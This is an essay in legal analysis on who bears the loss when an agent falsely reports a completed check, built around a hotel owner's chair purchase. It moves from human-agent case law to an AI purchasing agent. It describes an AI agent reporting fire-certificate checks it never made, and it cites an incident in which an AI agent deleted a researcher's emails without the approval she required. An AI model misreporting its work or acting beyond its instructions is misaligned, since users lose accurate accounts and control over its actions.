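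An incomplete report causes the principal financial loss only indirectly, by depriving her of a chance to act. A court therefore has to work out what she would have done with a complete report.

Imagine a hotel owner asks an agent to buy 200 upholstered chairs of a model she has chosen, check that each has a fire certificate, and report to her. He will earn a 5 per cent commission on the purchase. He pays $38,000 of her money, or $190 a chair, and reports that he has checked all the fire certificates, but 60 of the chairs have none. The shop gives full refunds for 14 days, but the owner sees no reason to return anything. Five weeks later, a fire inspector finds the 60 chairs in the ballroom and fines the hotel $3,000.

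The owner has to pay the fine, and she cannot reopen the refund period by telling the shop that her agent misled her. Her claim against the agent depends on what she would have done if he had told her about the 60 chairs on the day they arrived. If she would have sent them back, she would have received a refund of $11,400 (60 × $190), and the inspector would have found nothing wrong. In that case, the false report cost her $14,400, which is the lost refund plus the fine.

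This assumes that the chairs are now worthless to her. If a film company buys them as props for $1,400, she must credit the agent with that sum, which reduces her loss to $13,000. She cannot add the price of 60 replacements, because she would have had to buy those anyway.

If the shop had given no refunds, she would have been left with the chairs whatever the agent reported. His false report would then have cost her only the fine, provided that a true one would have led her to keep the chairs out of the ballroom. (If she had told him to buy only certified chairs, he would also have broken an instruction by buying these 60, and he might owe her their price even if he had reported the problem honestly.)

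| Could she get a refund? | What would have happened after a true report? | Lost refund | Avoidable fine | Loss from the false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | She returns the 60 chairs | $11,400 | $3,000 | $14,400 |
| Yes | She returns them, but the inspector has already come | $11,400 | $0 | $11,400 |
| No | She puts them in storage | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Yes or no | She uses them anyway | $0 | $0 | $0 |

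The table holds only if the court lets the hotel pass the fine on to the agent. Some courts don't allow this when the fine punishes the principal's own fault.

In the last row, the owner has a wedding that weekend and would have used the chairs even if she had known. The agent's report is just as false as in the first row, but he owes no damages for her losses because she would have suffered them anyway. An owner who has paid a fine will insist that she would have returned the chairs, and may well believe it. A court would look for evidence from before the fine, such as her response to an earlier warning about uncertified curtains. If the evidence is unclear, the result may depend on who has the burden of proof. In *Keppel v. Wheeler*, Lord Justice Atkin placed that burden on the agents.

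### Whether strict accounting avoids the question

An accounting claim might seem to help the principal avoid this problem. If she successfully challenges an unauthorised payment in the agent's account, which lawyers call "falsifying" it, he must put the money back. On a strict view, what she would have done if he had reported the truth does not matter.

A bank relied on this view in *AIB Group (UK) Plc v Mark Redler & Co Solicitors* (2014), a UK Supreme Court case. In 2006, AIB agreed to lend Mr and Mrs Sondhi £3.3 million against their home, valued at £4.25 million. Barclays already had a mortgage on the house for about £1.5 million, spread over two accounts. AIB's solicitors held the loan money on trust and were supposed to pay off Barclays so that AIB would be repaid first if the house had to be sold. They mistook the amount owed on one account for the total, paid Barclays about £1.2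 million and sent the rest to the Sondhis. Barclays was still owed about £309,000 and refused to give up its mortgage.

The solicitors did not tell AIB immediately, because they hoped to fix the problem. The Sondhis promised to pay Barclays but didn't, and AIB had to accept ranking behind Barclays. The Sondhis later defaulted, and in 2011 Barclays sold the house for only £1.2 million, of which AIB received £867,697.

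AIB claimed the whole loan less what it had recovered, or about £2.5 million in the court's round figures. It argued that the solicitors had paid out the money without authority and had to restore all of it. The solicitors argued that they owed only what AIB had lost by being second in line. The trial judge awarded £273,777 plus interest, and the Supreme Court upheld the award.

The judge had found that AIB was keen to make the loan. If the solicitors had discovered the problem in time and asked for instructions, AIB would have told them to pay Barclays in full and carry on. It would still have lent £3.3 million to borrowers who defaulted, secured on a house worth far less than its valuation. Lord Toulson reasoned that an award reflecting neither the loss the solicitors had caused nor any profit they had made would be a penalty. He left open whether fraud might call for a different rule.

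The decision has serious critics, including the former judge Lord Millett, who held that a trustee who misapplies money must restore it in full. Lord Justice Bowen, a nineteenth-century judge, argued for strictness by imagining a robber in Pall Mall who claims in his defence that somebody in the next street would have stolen the purse anyway. Lord Toulson agreed that no court would accept that defence, but pointed out that AIB had chosen to take the risk that the Sondhis would default. This is a good answer because the solicitors had only increased a risk their client wanted to take.

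AIB also relied on the solicitors' delay in reporting their mistake. Professional rules required them to correct the mistake promptly, and the court agreed that they were at fault for not telling the bank. They might have faced disciplinary proceedings, but the delay did not increase the damages because most of AIB's loss would have happened anyway. If AIB had proved that an earlier report would have led it to recover more from the Sondhis, it would have shown that the delay caused a separate loss.

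Lord Reed also discussed a Canadian decision about silence, *Canson Enterprises Ltd v Boughton & Co* (1991). Developers bought land through lawyers who knew, but did not tell them, that a third party was making a secret profit on the sale. The development then failed because engineers and contractors were negligent. The developers argued that the lawyers should pay for the failure because they would not have bought the land if they had known about the profit. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the claim because the secret profit had nothing to do with the bad engineering, even though honest lawyers might have kept the developers out of the project.

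The hotel owner faces the same limit. If a waiter trips over one of the 60 chairs and breaks his wrist, the agent is not responsible for the injury, because the waiter could have tripped over any chair. This holds even though the owner could argue that she would have returned that chair to the shop if the report had been true. The agent would have much more trouble escaping liability if a cigarette set one of the chairs alight, because checking fire certificates is meant to prevent that.

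An agent can also owe more for a lie than for carelessness. Lord Reed explained that a negligent person generally pays only for reasonably foreseeable consequences, while someone who deliberately deceives another must pay for all the losses the deceit causes. Under all these rules, a principal who learns the truth and stays silent may have to bear the losses that result from her silence.

### Commission and expenses

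The agent's commission on the chairs is 5 per cent of $38,000, or $1,900. DeMott explains that a principal can ask a court to make a disloyal agent forfeit his pay, even if she cannot prove any loss. This can give her a windfall, since she may keep the benefit of his work without paying for it. But forfeiture discourages disloyalty, and the amount is easy to calculate, since it is what he earned. The Restatement of 1958 treated forfeiture as mandatory, but more recent decisions leave it to the court's discretion.

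An incomplete report does not by itself prove disloyalty. If the agent checked 140 chairs and honestly forgot a second delivery, he will probably keep his $1,900 commission, as the estate agents in *Keppel* kept theirs. If he never opened a box and wrote the report to collect his money sooner, he may well lose it. Forfeiture matters most when the owner would have used the chairs anyway, because she then has no damages to claim and can recover only the commission.

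Courts also decide how much of an agent's pay to take. DeMott describes an adviser at a small investment bank who worked on four deals in his last 18 months and secretly accepted investment opportunities for himself in three of them. The bank had not paid him deal by deal, so the court measured the forfeiture by how long he had been disloyal. He also had to hand over his profits. The hotel's agent earned his commission on a single purchase, so he could forfeit the whole $1,900.

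The principal can also owe the agent money. Under § 8.14 of the Restatement, a principal must indemnify the agent as their contract provides. Unless they have agreed otherwise, the principal must also reimburse payments the agent had authority to make and cover the agent's losses that the principal should fairly bear.

If the agent paid $600 of his own money to have the chairs delivered, the owner has to refund it even though his report was false, because she had authorised the delivery and has the chairs. But if he had paid the inspector's $3,000 fine himself, hoping she would never hear of it, he could not expect a refund, because his false report had caused the fine.

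A court can set these sums against each other. If the agent made an honest mistake and the owner would have returned the chairs, he owes her $14,400 and she owes him $2,500 in commission and expenses, so he pays $11,900. If he forfeits the commission, he pays $13,800.

### When the records are missing

Nobody can make these calculations without knowing which chairs had certificates. An agent who kept no records will struggle to justify his payments, and one who destroyed his records may be worse off, because the court can make assumptions about what they contained.

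In *Gray v Haig and Son* (1855), an agent who sold whisky on commission sued his principals for an account of what they owed him, but he had destroyed his own books after the dispute began. The judge presumed the facts least favourable to the agent that were consistent with what the parties had admitted or proved, including that the books would have confirmed the evidence of the principals' witness. He contrasted this with another case, in which a partner had thrown out old books long after an arbitration had settled the accounts. That partner had done nothing suspicious, and the judge did not hold it against him.

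The judge took the principle from *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy had found a jewel and taken it to a goldsmith to be valued. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones, offered the boy three halfpence, and gave him back the empty socket when he refused. Since the goldsmith would not produce the stones, the court told the jury to value them as the finest that would fit the socket.

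The Court of Appeal's *Zabihi v Janzemini & Ors* (2009) shows how far this presumption can extend. In 2002 Zabihi gave Janzemini four sets of diamond and gold jewellery to sell. A few weeks later, Janzemini told him thieves had taken it. In 2006, after Zabihi sued, Janzemini produced some jewellery worth about £30,000 and claimed it was what Zabihi had given him. The trial judge did not believe Janzemini, but also found that Zabihi had fabricated a letter describing the missing pieces.

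The Court of Appeal held that the presumption could not settle the value, because both men had lied and the presumptions against them cancelled out. There was also nothing like the empty socket to limit the guesswork. The trial judge had instead started from the sale prices the two men had discussed, between £340,000 and £500,000, allowed for the large mark-up on private sales, and awarded £125,000. The Court of Appeal upheld this figure, although Janzemini had argued for £2 and Zabihi for £500,000. It also repeated an earlier warning that the presumption can resolve a judge's doubts but cannot require him to accept evidence he does not believe.

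The hotel's agent might have made notes when the chairs arrived and deleted them once the owner complained. He now claims that only 20 chairs came without certificates and that her staff lost the certificates for the other 40, which would reduce the lost refund from $11,400 to $3,800. A court unsure how many certificates were missing on arrival could presume that his notes recorded all 60 as missing. It could not presume that they recorded 100, because the owner has 140 certificates in her office. The presumption also could not establish that she would have returned the chairs, since the agent's notes would not have recorded that.

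## Who bears the loss when an AI agent's report is incomplete

Suppose the hotel owner had used an AI agent to buy the chairs. She pays $200 a month to a purchasing service, which runs the agent on a model it rents from another company, the provider. Like the human buyer, the agent falsely reports that it checked all the fire certificates, although 60 of the 200 chairs have none. The owner would have returned those 60 if she had known.

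Her loss is again $14,400, the lost refund plus the inspector's fine. But her contract limits the service's liability to the $2,400 in fees she paid in the past year. Even if she wins, she bears the other $12,000.

Whether anyone else must bear more of the loss depends on the shop's relationship with the hotel, the hotel's with the purchasing service, and the service's with the provider. The law is much clearer about the shop than about the two companies.

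### The shop and the hotel

The owner cannot escape the sale by proving that nobody at the hotel looked at the order. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute, two "electronic agents" can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* uses the same words, and according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Act. An electronic agent in this sense is a tool. The drafters give the example of a company whose computer automatically orders goods when stock reaches a set level, and they treat the order as the company's own act.

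The Act protects people better against a shop's software than against their own. If the owner herself had typed 2,000 instead of 200 into the shop's ordering system, and the system had given her no chance to correct the number, section 10 would let her undo the order, provided she told the shop promptly, returned the chairs and had not used them. If her own AI agent orders 2,000, she can rely only on the ordinary law of mistake.

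The computer in the drafters' example follows a fixed rule, but an AI agent chooses the shop and the chair itself and may do something its user would never have predicted. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) covers such systems in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which states can enact. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected result alone does not prevent attribution. Desai and Riedl cite a Washington Post article by a man whose AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. Article 7 would attribute that purchase to him.

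It may be debatable who "uses" a system that a purchasing service runs for a hotel. UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law lists relevant factors, including who deployed the system, who controls how it operates and who benefits from the action. The service has more control, but the hotel set the task, paid for the chairs and has them in its ballroom, so a court would probably treat the hotel as the user.

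Article 8, which states may leave out, gives the hotel a narrow defence. The shop could not rely on the order if the hotel could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that the hotel did not expect it. If the AI agent wrote "fire certificates required" on an order for a line that the shop's own catalogue marks as uncertified, the hotel's owner would have a good argument, because the shop could have seen the contradiction. If the order said nothing about certificates, the shop had no reason to suspect a mistake and can keep the money.

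Businesses can also agree in advance who bears these risks. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains terms for this purpose, though the May 2026 version was a working draft that the European Law Institute had not yet approved.

None of these rules covers what the AI agent told the owner. Under the Model Law, other law governs any claim she has against the company that supplies the system.

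### An injured guest

When someone is physically injured, other law also applies and other people may have claims. Suppose one of the uncertified chairs catches fire and burns a guest, who sues the hotel, the purchasing service and the provider.

In California, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm on its own. The section began as AB 316, which passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025) before the governor signed it (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

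It is less powerful than that suggests, because the guest must still prove her case. Under the general rule, as summarised in the California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the bill, people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care, except to the extent that the injured person's own carelessness caused the injury. The defendants can still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability, and each can argue that the others were at fault. The service could say that the hotel should have checked the chairs before letting guests sit on them. The guest also cannot simply treat the AI agent as the hotel's employee. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) lists holding a human vicariously liable for an autonomous AI agent among the unsolved problems.

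A company that may not argue "the AI did it" might argue, to the same effect, that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) answer in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the legal test is whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and that exactly how it happened matters less. Published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions have put companies on notice. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe one in which an AI agent deleted a security researcher's emails after she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. Studies of false work reports should also put companies on notice that an AI agent may report checks it never made.

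The guest's one clear advantage over the hotel is that the $2,400 limit does not bind her, because she never signed the contract with the purchasing service.

European law also favours the burned guest over the hotel. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when deciding whether it is defective. The guest could claim under the directive if she can trace her burns to a defect in the AI agent, but the hotel could not, because the directive does not compensate purely financial loss.

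A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people prove fault in claims outside contract, partly through presumptions against companies that withheld evidence. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. The hotel's claim against the service therefore depends mainly on national law and the contract.

### The hotel and the purchasing service

Contracts for business software often contain three clauses that affect who bears the loss from an incomplete report. The supplier provides the software "as is" and does not promise that its output is accurate. The customer agrees to check the output before relying on it. The supplier's total liability cannot exceed the fees for some period, often a year.

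The table shows what the hotel recovers if all its evidence is good. In the third row, the hotel joined the service only three months before the loss.

| What the contract provides | The service pays | The hotel bears |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to check certificates, and no cap | $14,400 | $0 |
| The same promise, capped at the past year's fees | $2,400 | $12,000 |
| The same promise and cap, but only three months of fees | $600 | $13,800 |
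| No promise of accuracy | $0 | $14,400 |

The cap depends on the price of the software, so it would still be $2,400 if the hotel had spent $380,000 on chairs. The human agent in the earlier version earned $1,900 for this one purchase and was liable for the full $14,400. He could have negotiated a cap too, but he would have had to propose it to the owner, who might have hired someone else. She is unlikely to persuade a software company to change its standard terms.

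The clause on checking output is the hardest to justify. The owner asked for a check of the certificates, and if she has to repeat it, she has received little for her money. The service will reply that it sold her software for finding and buying furniture, at a price too low to cover inspecting 200 chairs. The outcome may depend largely on what the service advertised. If it promised on its website to "verify every certificate", a court might find it harder to accept small print under which it promised nothing.

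Public enforcement gives her little help. Genasci Smith and colleagues report that Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI agents. Colorado repealed its broad AI statute in May 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with narrower transparency duties. The Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, including DoNotPay, which advertised an AI lawyer. Those cases concerned marketing and did not establish that a customer can recover her loss when an AI agent gives a false account of a particular job.

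She could also argue that the purchasing service was legally her agent. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, think this is possible when a company operates a system that buys things for its customers. A court would probably look at how the customer set up the system and what terms she accepted. Some companies already state in their terms that they act as the customer's agent, perhaps because courts are familiar with agency or because customers find it reassuring. Others may prefer to call themselves independent contractors.

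In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a related argument to proceed, that a company selling software to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. The decision did not concern what a software company must report to its own customer, so it supports the hotel only modestly. If the owner won this point, the service would owe her a duty to inform, but it would still rely on the cap.

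To get past the cap, she might allege fraud. Under section 1668 of California's Civil Code, people cannot contract out of responsibility for their own fraud. She relied on a false statement, but fraud generally requires someone who knew the statement was false or made it without caring whether it was true, and no employee of the service had read it. A court would have to find that state of mind in the company's records or in its decision to sell a system it knew was unreliable. No court seems to have ruled on whether an AI agent's false report can be fraud by its deployer.

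### The purchasing service and the provider

The service may say that the model was at fault. It could then pay the hotel $2,400 and try to recover the money from the model's provider, whose contract probably contains the same three clauses.

The provider's cap matters mainly when a fault in the model affects many customers at once. The service might pay $60,000 a year for a model that it uses for all its customers, and a cap at that level would easily cover one customer's claim of $2,400. But if 100 hotels receive the same false report in the same month, the service could owe them $240,000. It could recover at most $60,000 from the provider and would have to pay the other $180,000 itself. A firm of human buyers seldom has this problem, because one careless employee does not make all the others careless at the same time.

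The service must also prove that the provider was at fault. The false report may have come from the model, from the service's instructions, or from a program that showed the model only the first 140 certificates. Cheong and colleagues raise this problem of causation, but the service is in a better position to solve it than the hotel, because the service wrote the instructions and can repeat the purchase with a different model. If two other models make the same mistake, the provider is probably not at fault.

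The hotel might try to avoid the cap in its contract with the service by suing the provider directly. Without a contract with the provider, it would usually have to sue for negligence or product liability, and American courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss in those cases. The owner's case differs most from the burned guest's on this point, because the guest suffered a physical injury.

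### Whether the log counts as knowledge

Suppose the shop's web page stated that 60 of the chairs had no certificate. The AI agent opened the page, and the text is in its log, but no person read it before the inspector came.

If an employee had read the page, the law of imputation would treat the hotel as knowing what was on it. That rule does not apply directly to software. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on what the user of an automated system knows or intends, but left the matter to judges. One suggestion had been to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put to use.

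The answer should depend on who is relying on the log. If the hotel sues the shop for selling it uncertified chairs, the shop will say that it disclosed the problem on the page. That is a strong reply, since the shop put the warning where buyers would see it and should not be worse off because the hotel sent software to read it.

There has to be some limit, however, because an AI agent may open 400 pages where an employee would open five, and nobody would say that the employee knew what was on the other 395. A reasonable test would be what a careful human buyer would have noticed while buying these chairs. That includes what is on the chairs' own page, but not a complaint on page 12 of an online forum, even if the AI agent loaded it.

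The purchasing service has a much weaker case if it tells the owner that she "knew" about the certificates because the log was on her account page. A human agent cannot defend himself by imputing his own knowledge to the principal he failed to inform, and a company that runs software should be in no better position. In a similar example in the official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a car maker announces a recall on its website. The maker cannot use the Act to validate that notice against a buyer who never logged on, even if the purchase contract said notices would come that way. The owner's position would change if she had opened the log and read the line about the 60 chairs.

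The same log is good evidence against the service. The service kept the log, could search it, and sent a report that contradicted it, so it had reason to know the report was false. No court appears to have decided any of these questions for an AI agent. The lawsuit *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation*, which Blycha and colleagues date to 16 November 2026, concerns the safeguards around OpenAI's models and what the company told the public about them. The case may help clarify how much care AI companies owe, but it is unlikely to settle what a hotel is taken to know from a log.

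### Moving the loss to the companies

Several proposals would make it easier for the owner to prove that a company is liable. She could still recover at most $2,400 unless the proposal also overrode the cap.

Under strict liability, the owner would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe the argument for treating AI failures like product defects. Users cannot see into the system or repair it, so the company, which can do both, should pay. But software resembles a service as well as a product, and service providers normally have to pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Gabison and Xian think that AI agents move closer to services as they become more autonomous. The chairs example fits that view because the owner wanted someone to do a job for her.

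The EU directive bars companies from capping their strict liability to an injured person by contract, but only for the kinds of harm it covers. To help the hotel, a legislature would have to extend strict liability to financial loss. Companies would then face claims of unpredictable size, because one customer might use the AI agent to buy chairs and another might use it to buy parts for a power station.

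Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage the use of AI agents altogether if companies cannot manage and insure the risk. How serious this problem is depends on how often reports go wrong. If one customer in 200 loses $14,400 each year, the service needs an extra $72 from each customer to cover the losses, or 3 per cent of the annual fee. If one customer in ten does, it needs $1,440 from each, or 60 per cent of the fee, and one may doubt whether it should be selling the product.

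A presumption against whoever controls the logs would be a smaller change. Courts already draw conclusions against an agent who destroys his books. Under a corresponding rule for AI agents, if the service could not produce a log, the court could presume that its AI agent had seen the warning about the 60 chairs. Similarly, under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence it was ordered to produce.

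This presumption puts little burden on an honest company, which only has to keep its records and hand them over. It must also apply to a company that never kept a log, or companies would have a reason to stop logging. UNCITRAL mentions operation logs as an example of what the law might require people to disclose, but recognises that a contracting party may have no access to them when another company runs the system. Whichever company could have kept the logs should therefore have the duty to produce them, and the service should have to secure access to the provider's records by contract.

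But a log, like the human agent's notes, cannot prove that the owner would have returned the chairs, and the presumption does not change the cap.

Another proposal is to place the loss on the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. Gabison and Xian trace this idea to the economic analysis of law, and Kolt's test for choosing between companies is similar. In the chair example, that party is probably the purchasing service. It could write a few lines of ordinary code to count the certificates, find 140 for 200 chairs and stop the AI agent from reporting that all was well. The provider could train its model to report more honestly, which would help many more people but would take longer and might not prevent this particular mistake. The owner could count the certificates herself, but every other customer would have to do the same, whereas the service needs to write the code only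 once.

If fault is less obvious and each company blames the other, the court may need experts to examine how one trained its model and how the other wrote its instructions, and their fees could easily exceed $14,400. A legislature could avoid this by making the deployer liable to the customer in every case and leaving the deployer to recover from the provider. The deployer is the company the customer knows, and it chose the model. Cheong and colleagues call for new legal rules to divide liability among the companies behind an AI agent, and this rule would fit their proposal. However, a small deployer could go bankrupt before it recovered anything.

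Genasci Smith and colleagues propose making the companies fiduciaries, mainly to secure their loyalty. A duty of loyalty would help the owner if the service had hidden the missing certificates because the shop was paying it a commission. But in this example nobody had a conflict of interest, and the AI agent just reported a check that it had not completed. With a duty of loyalty alone, the owner would probably still bear the $12,000 loss. She would need a fiduciary statute that also imposed a duty to inform and prevented the service from limiting its liability for breach.

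### The case for leaving the loss with the user

There are good reasons not to shift the whole loss to the companies. The owner chose an AI agent over a human buyer, presumably because it was cheaper, and she decided how much money to trust it with. She knows things the service does not, such as when the fire inspector usually comes and whether the chairs will stand in a ballroom or a locked storeroom. She can also inspect the chairs, and she may already have insurance. Gabison and Xian point out that someone who delegates work can be liable to outsiders for choosing an unsuitable agent or failing to supervise it. If the owner is expected to choose and supervise the agent carefully to protect her guests, it would be odd not to expect the same care when her own money is at risk.

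They also argue from contract. Providers cannot foresee everything customers will do with an AI agent and may refuse to accept risks they cannot measure. Providers and customers can divide those risks by agreement, provided that legislators and courts first make clear who is liable when there is no agreement. A hotel that wants more protection could pay for it. The service might offer a limit of $40,000 on a single purchase for an extra $100, or a third company might take on the risk. Stern and Greenwood see a precedent in the payments business, where a "merchant of record" assumes some of the liability of the company whose goods it sells.

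This argument is convincing for risks that the owner knows about. If the AI agent had reported, "I found certificates for 140 chairs and none for the other 60", she could have returned the 60 or kept them at her own risk. If she had kept them, she should pay the fine and have no claim against anyone. The argument is much weaker when the report is false. The AI agent had told her that it had counted the certificates, so she did not count them herself. A customer also cannot sensibly buy extra protection without knowing how often the reports are wrong, and the service is more likely than the customer to know this.

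A legislature could therefore keep the caps for most failures, including a poor choice of chair or a missed discount, but remove them when an AI agent reports a check that its own records show it did not make. The hotel would then recover its $14,400 if it proved that it would have returned the chairs. The service could avoid this liability by comparing each report with its logs before sending it, or by having the AI agent state which checks it had not made. It could still sell an AI agent that makes no checks, as long as the customer knows.
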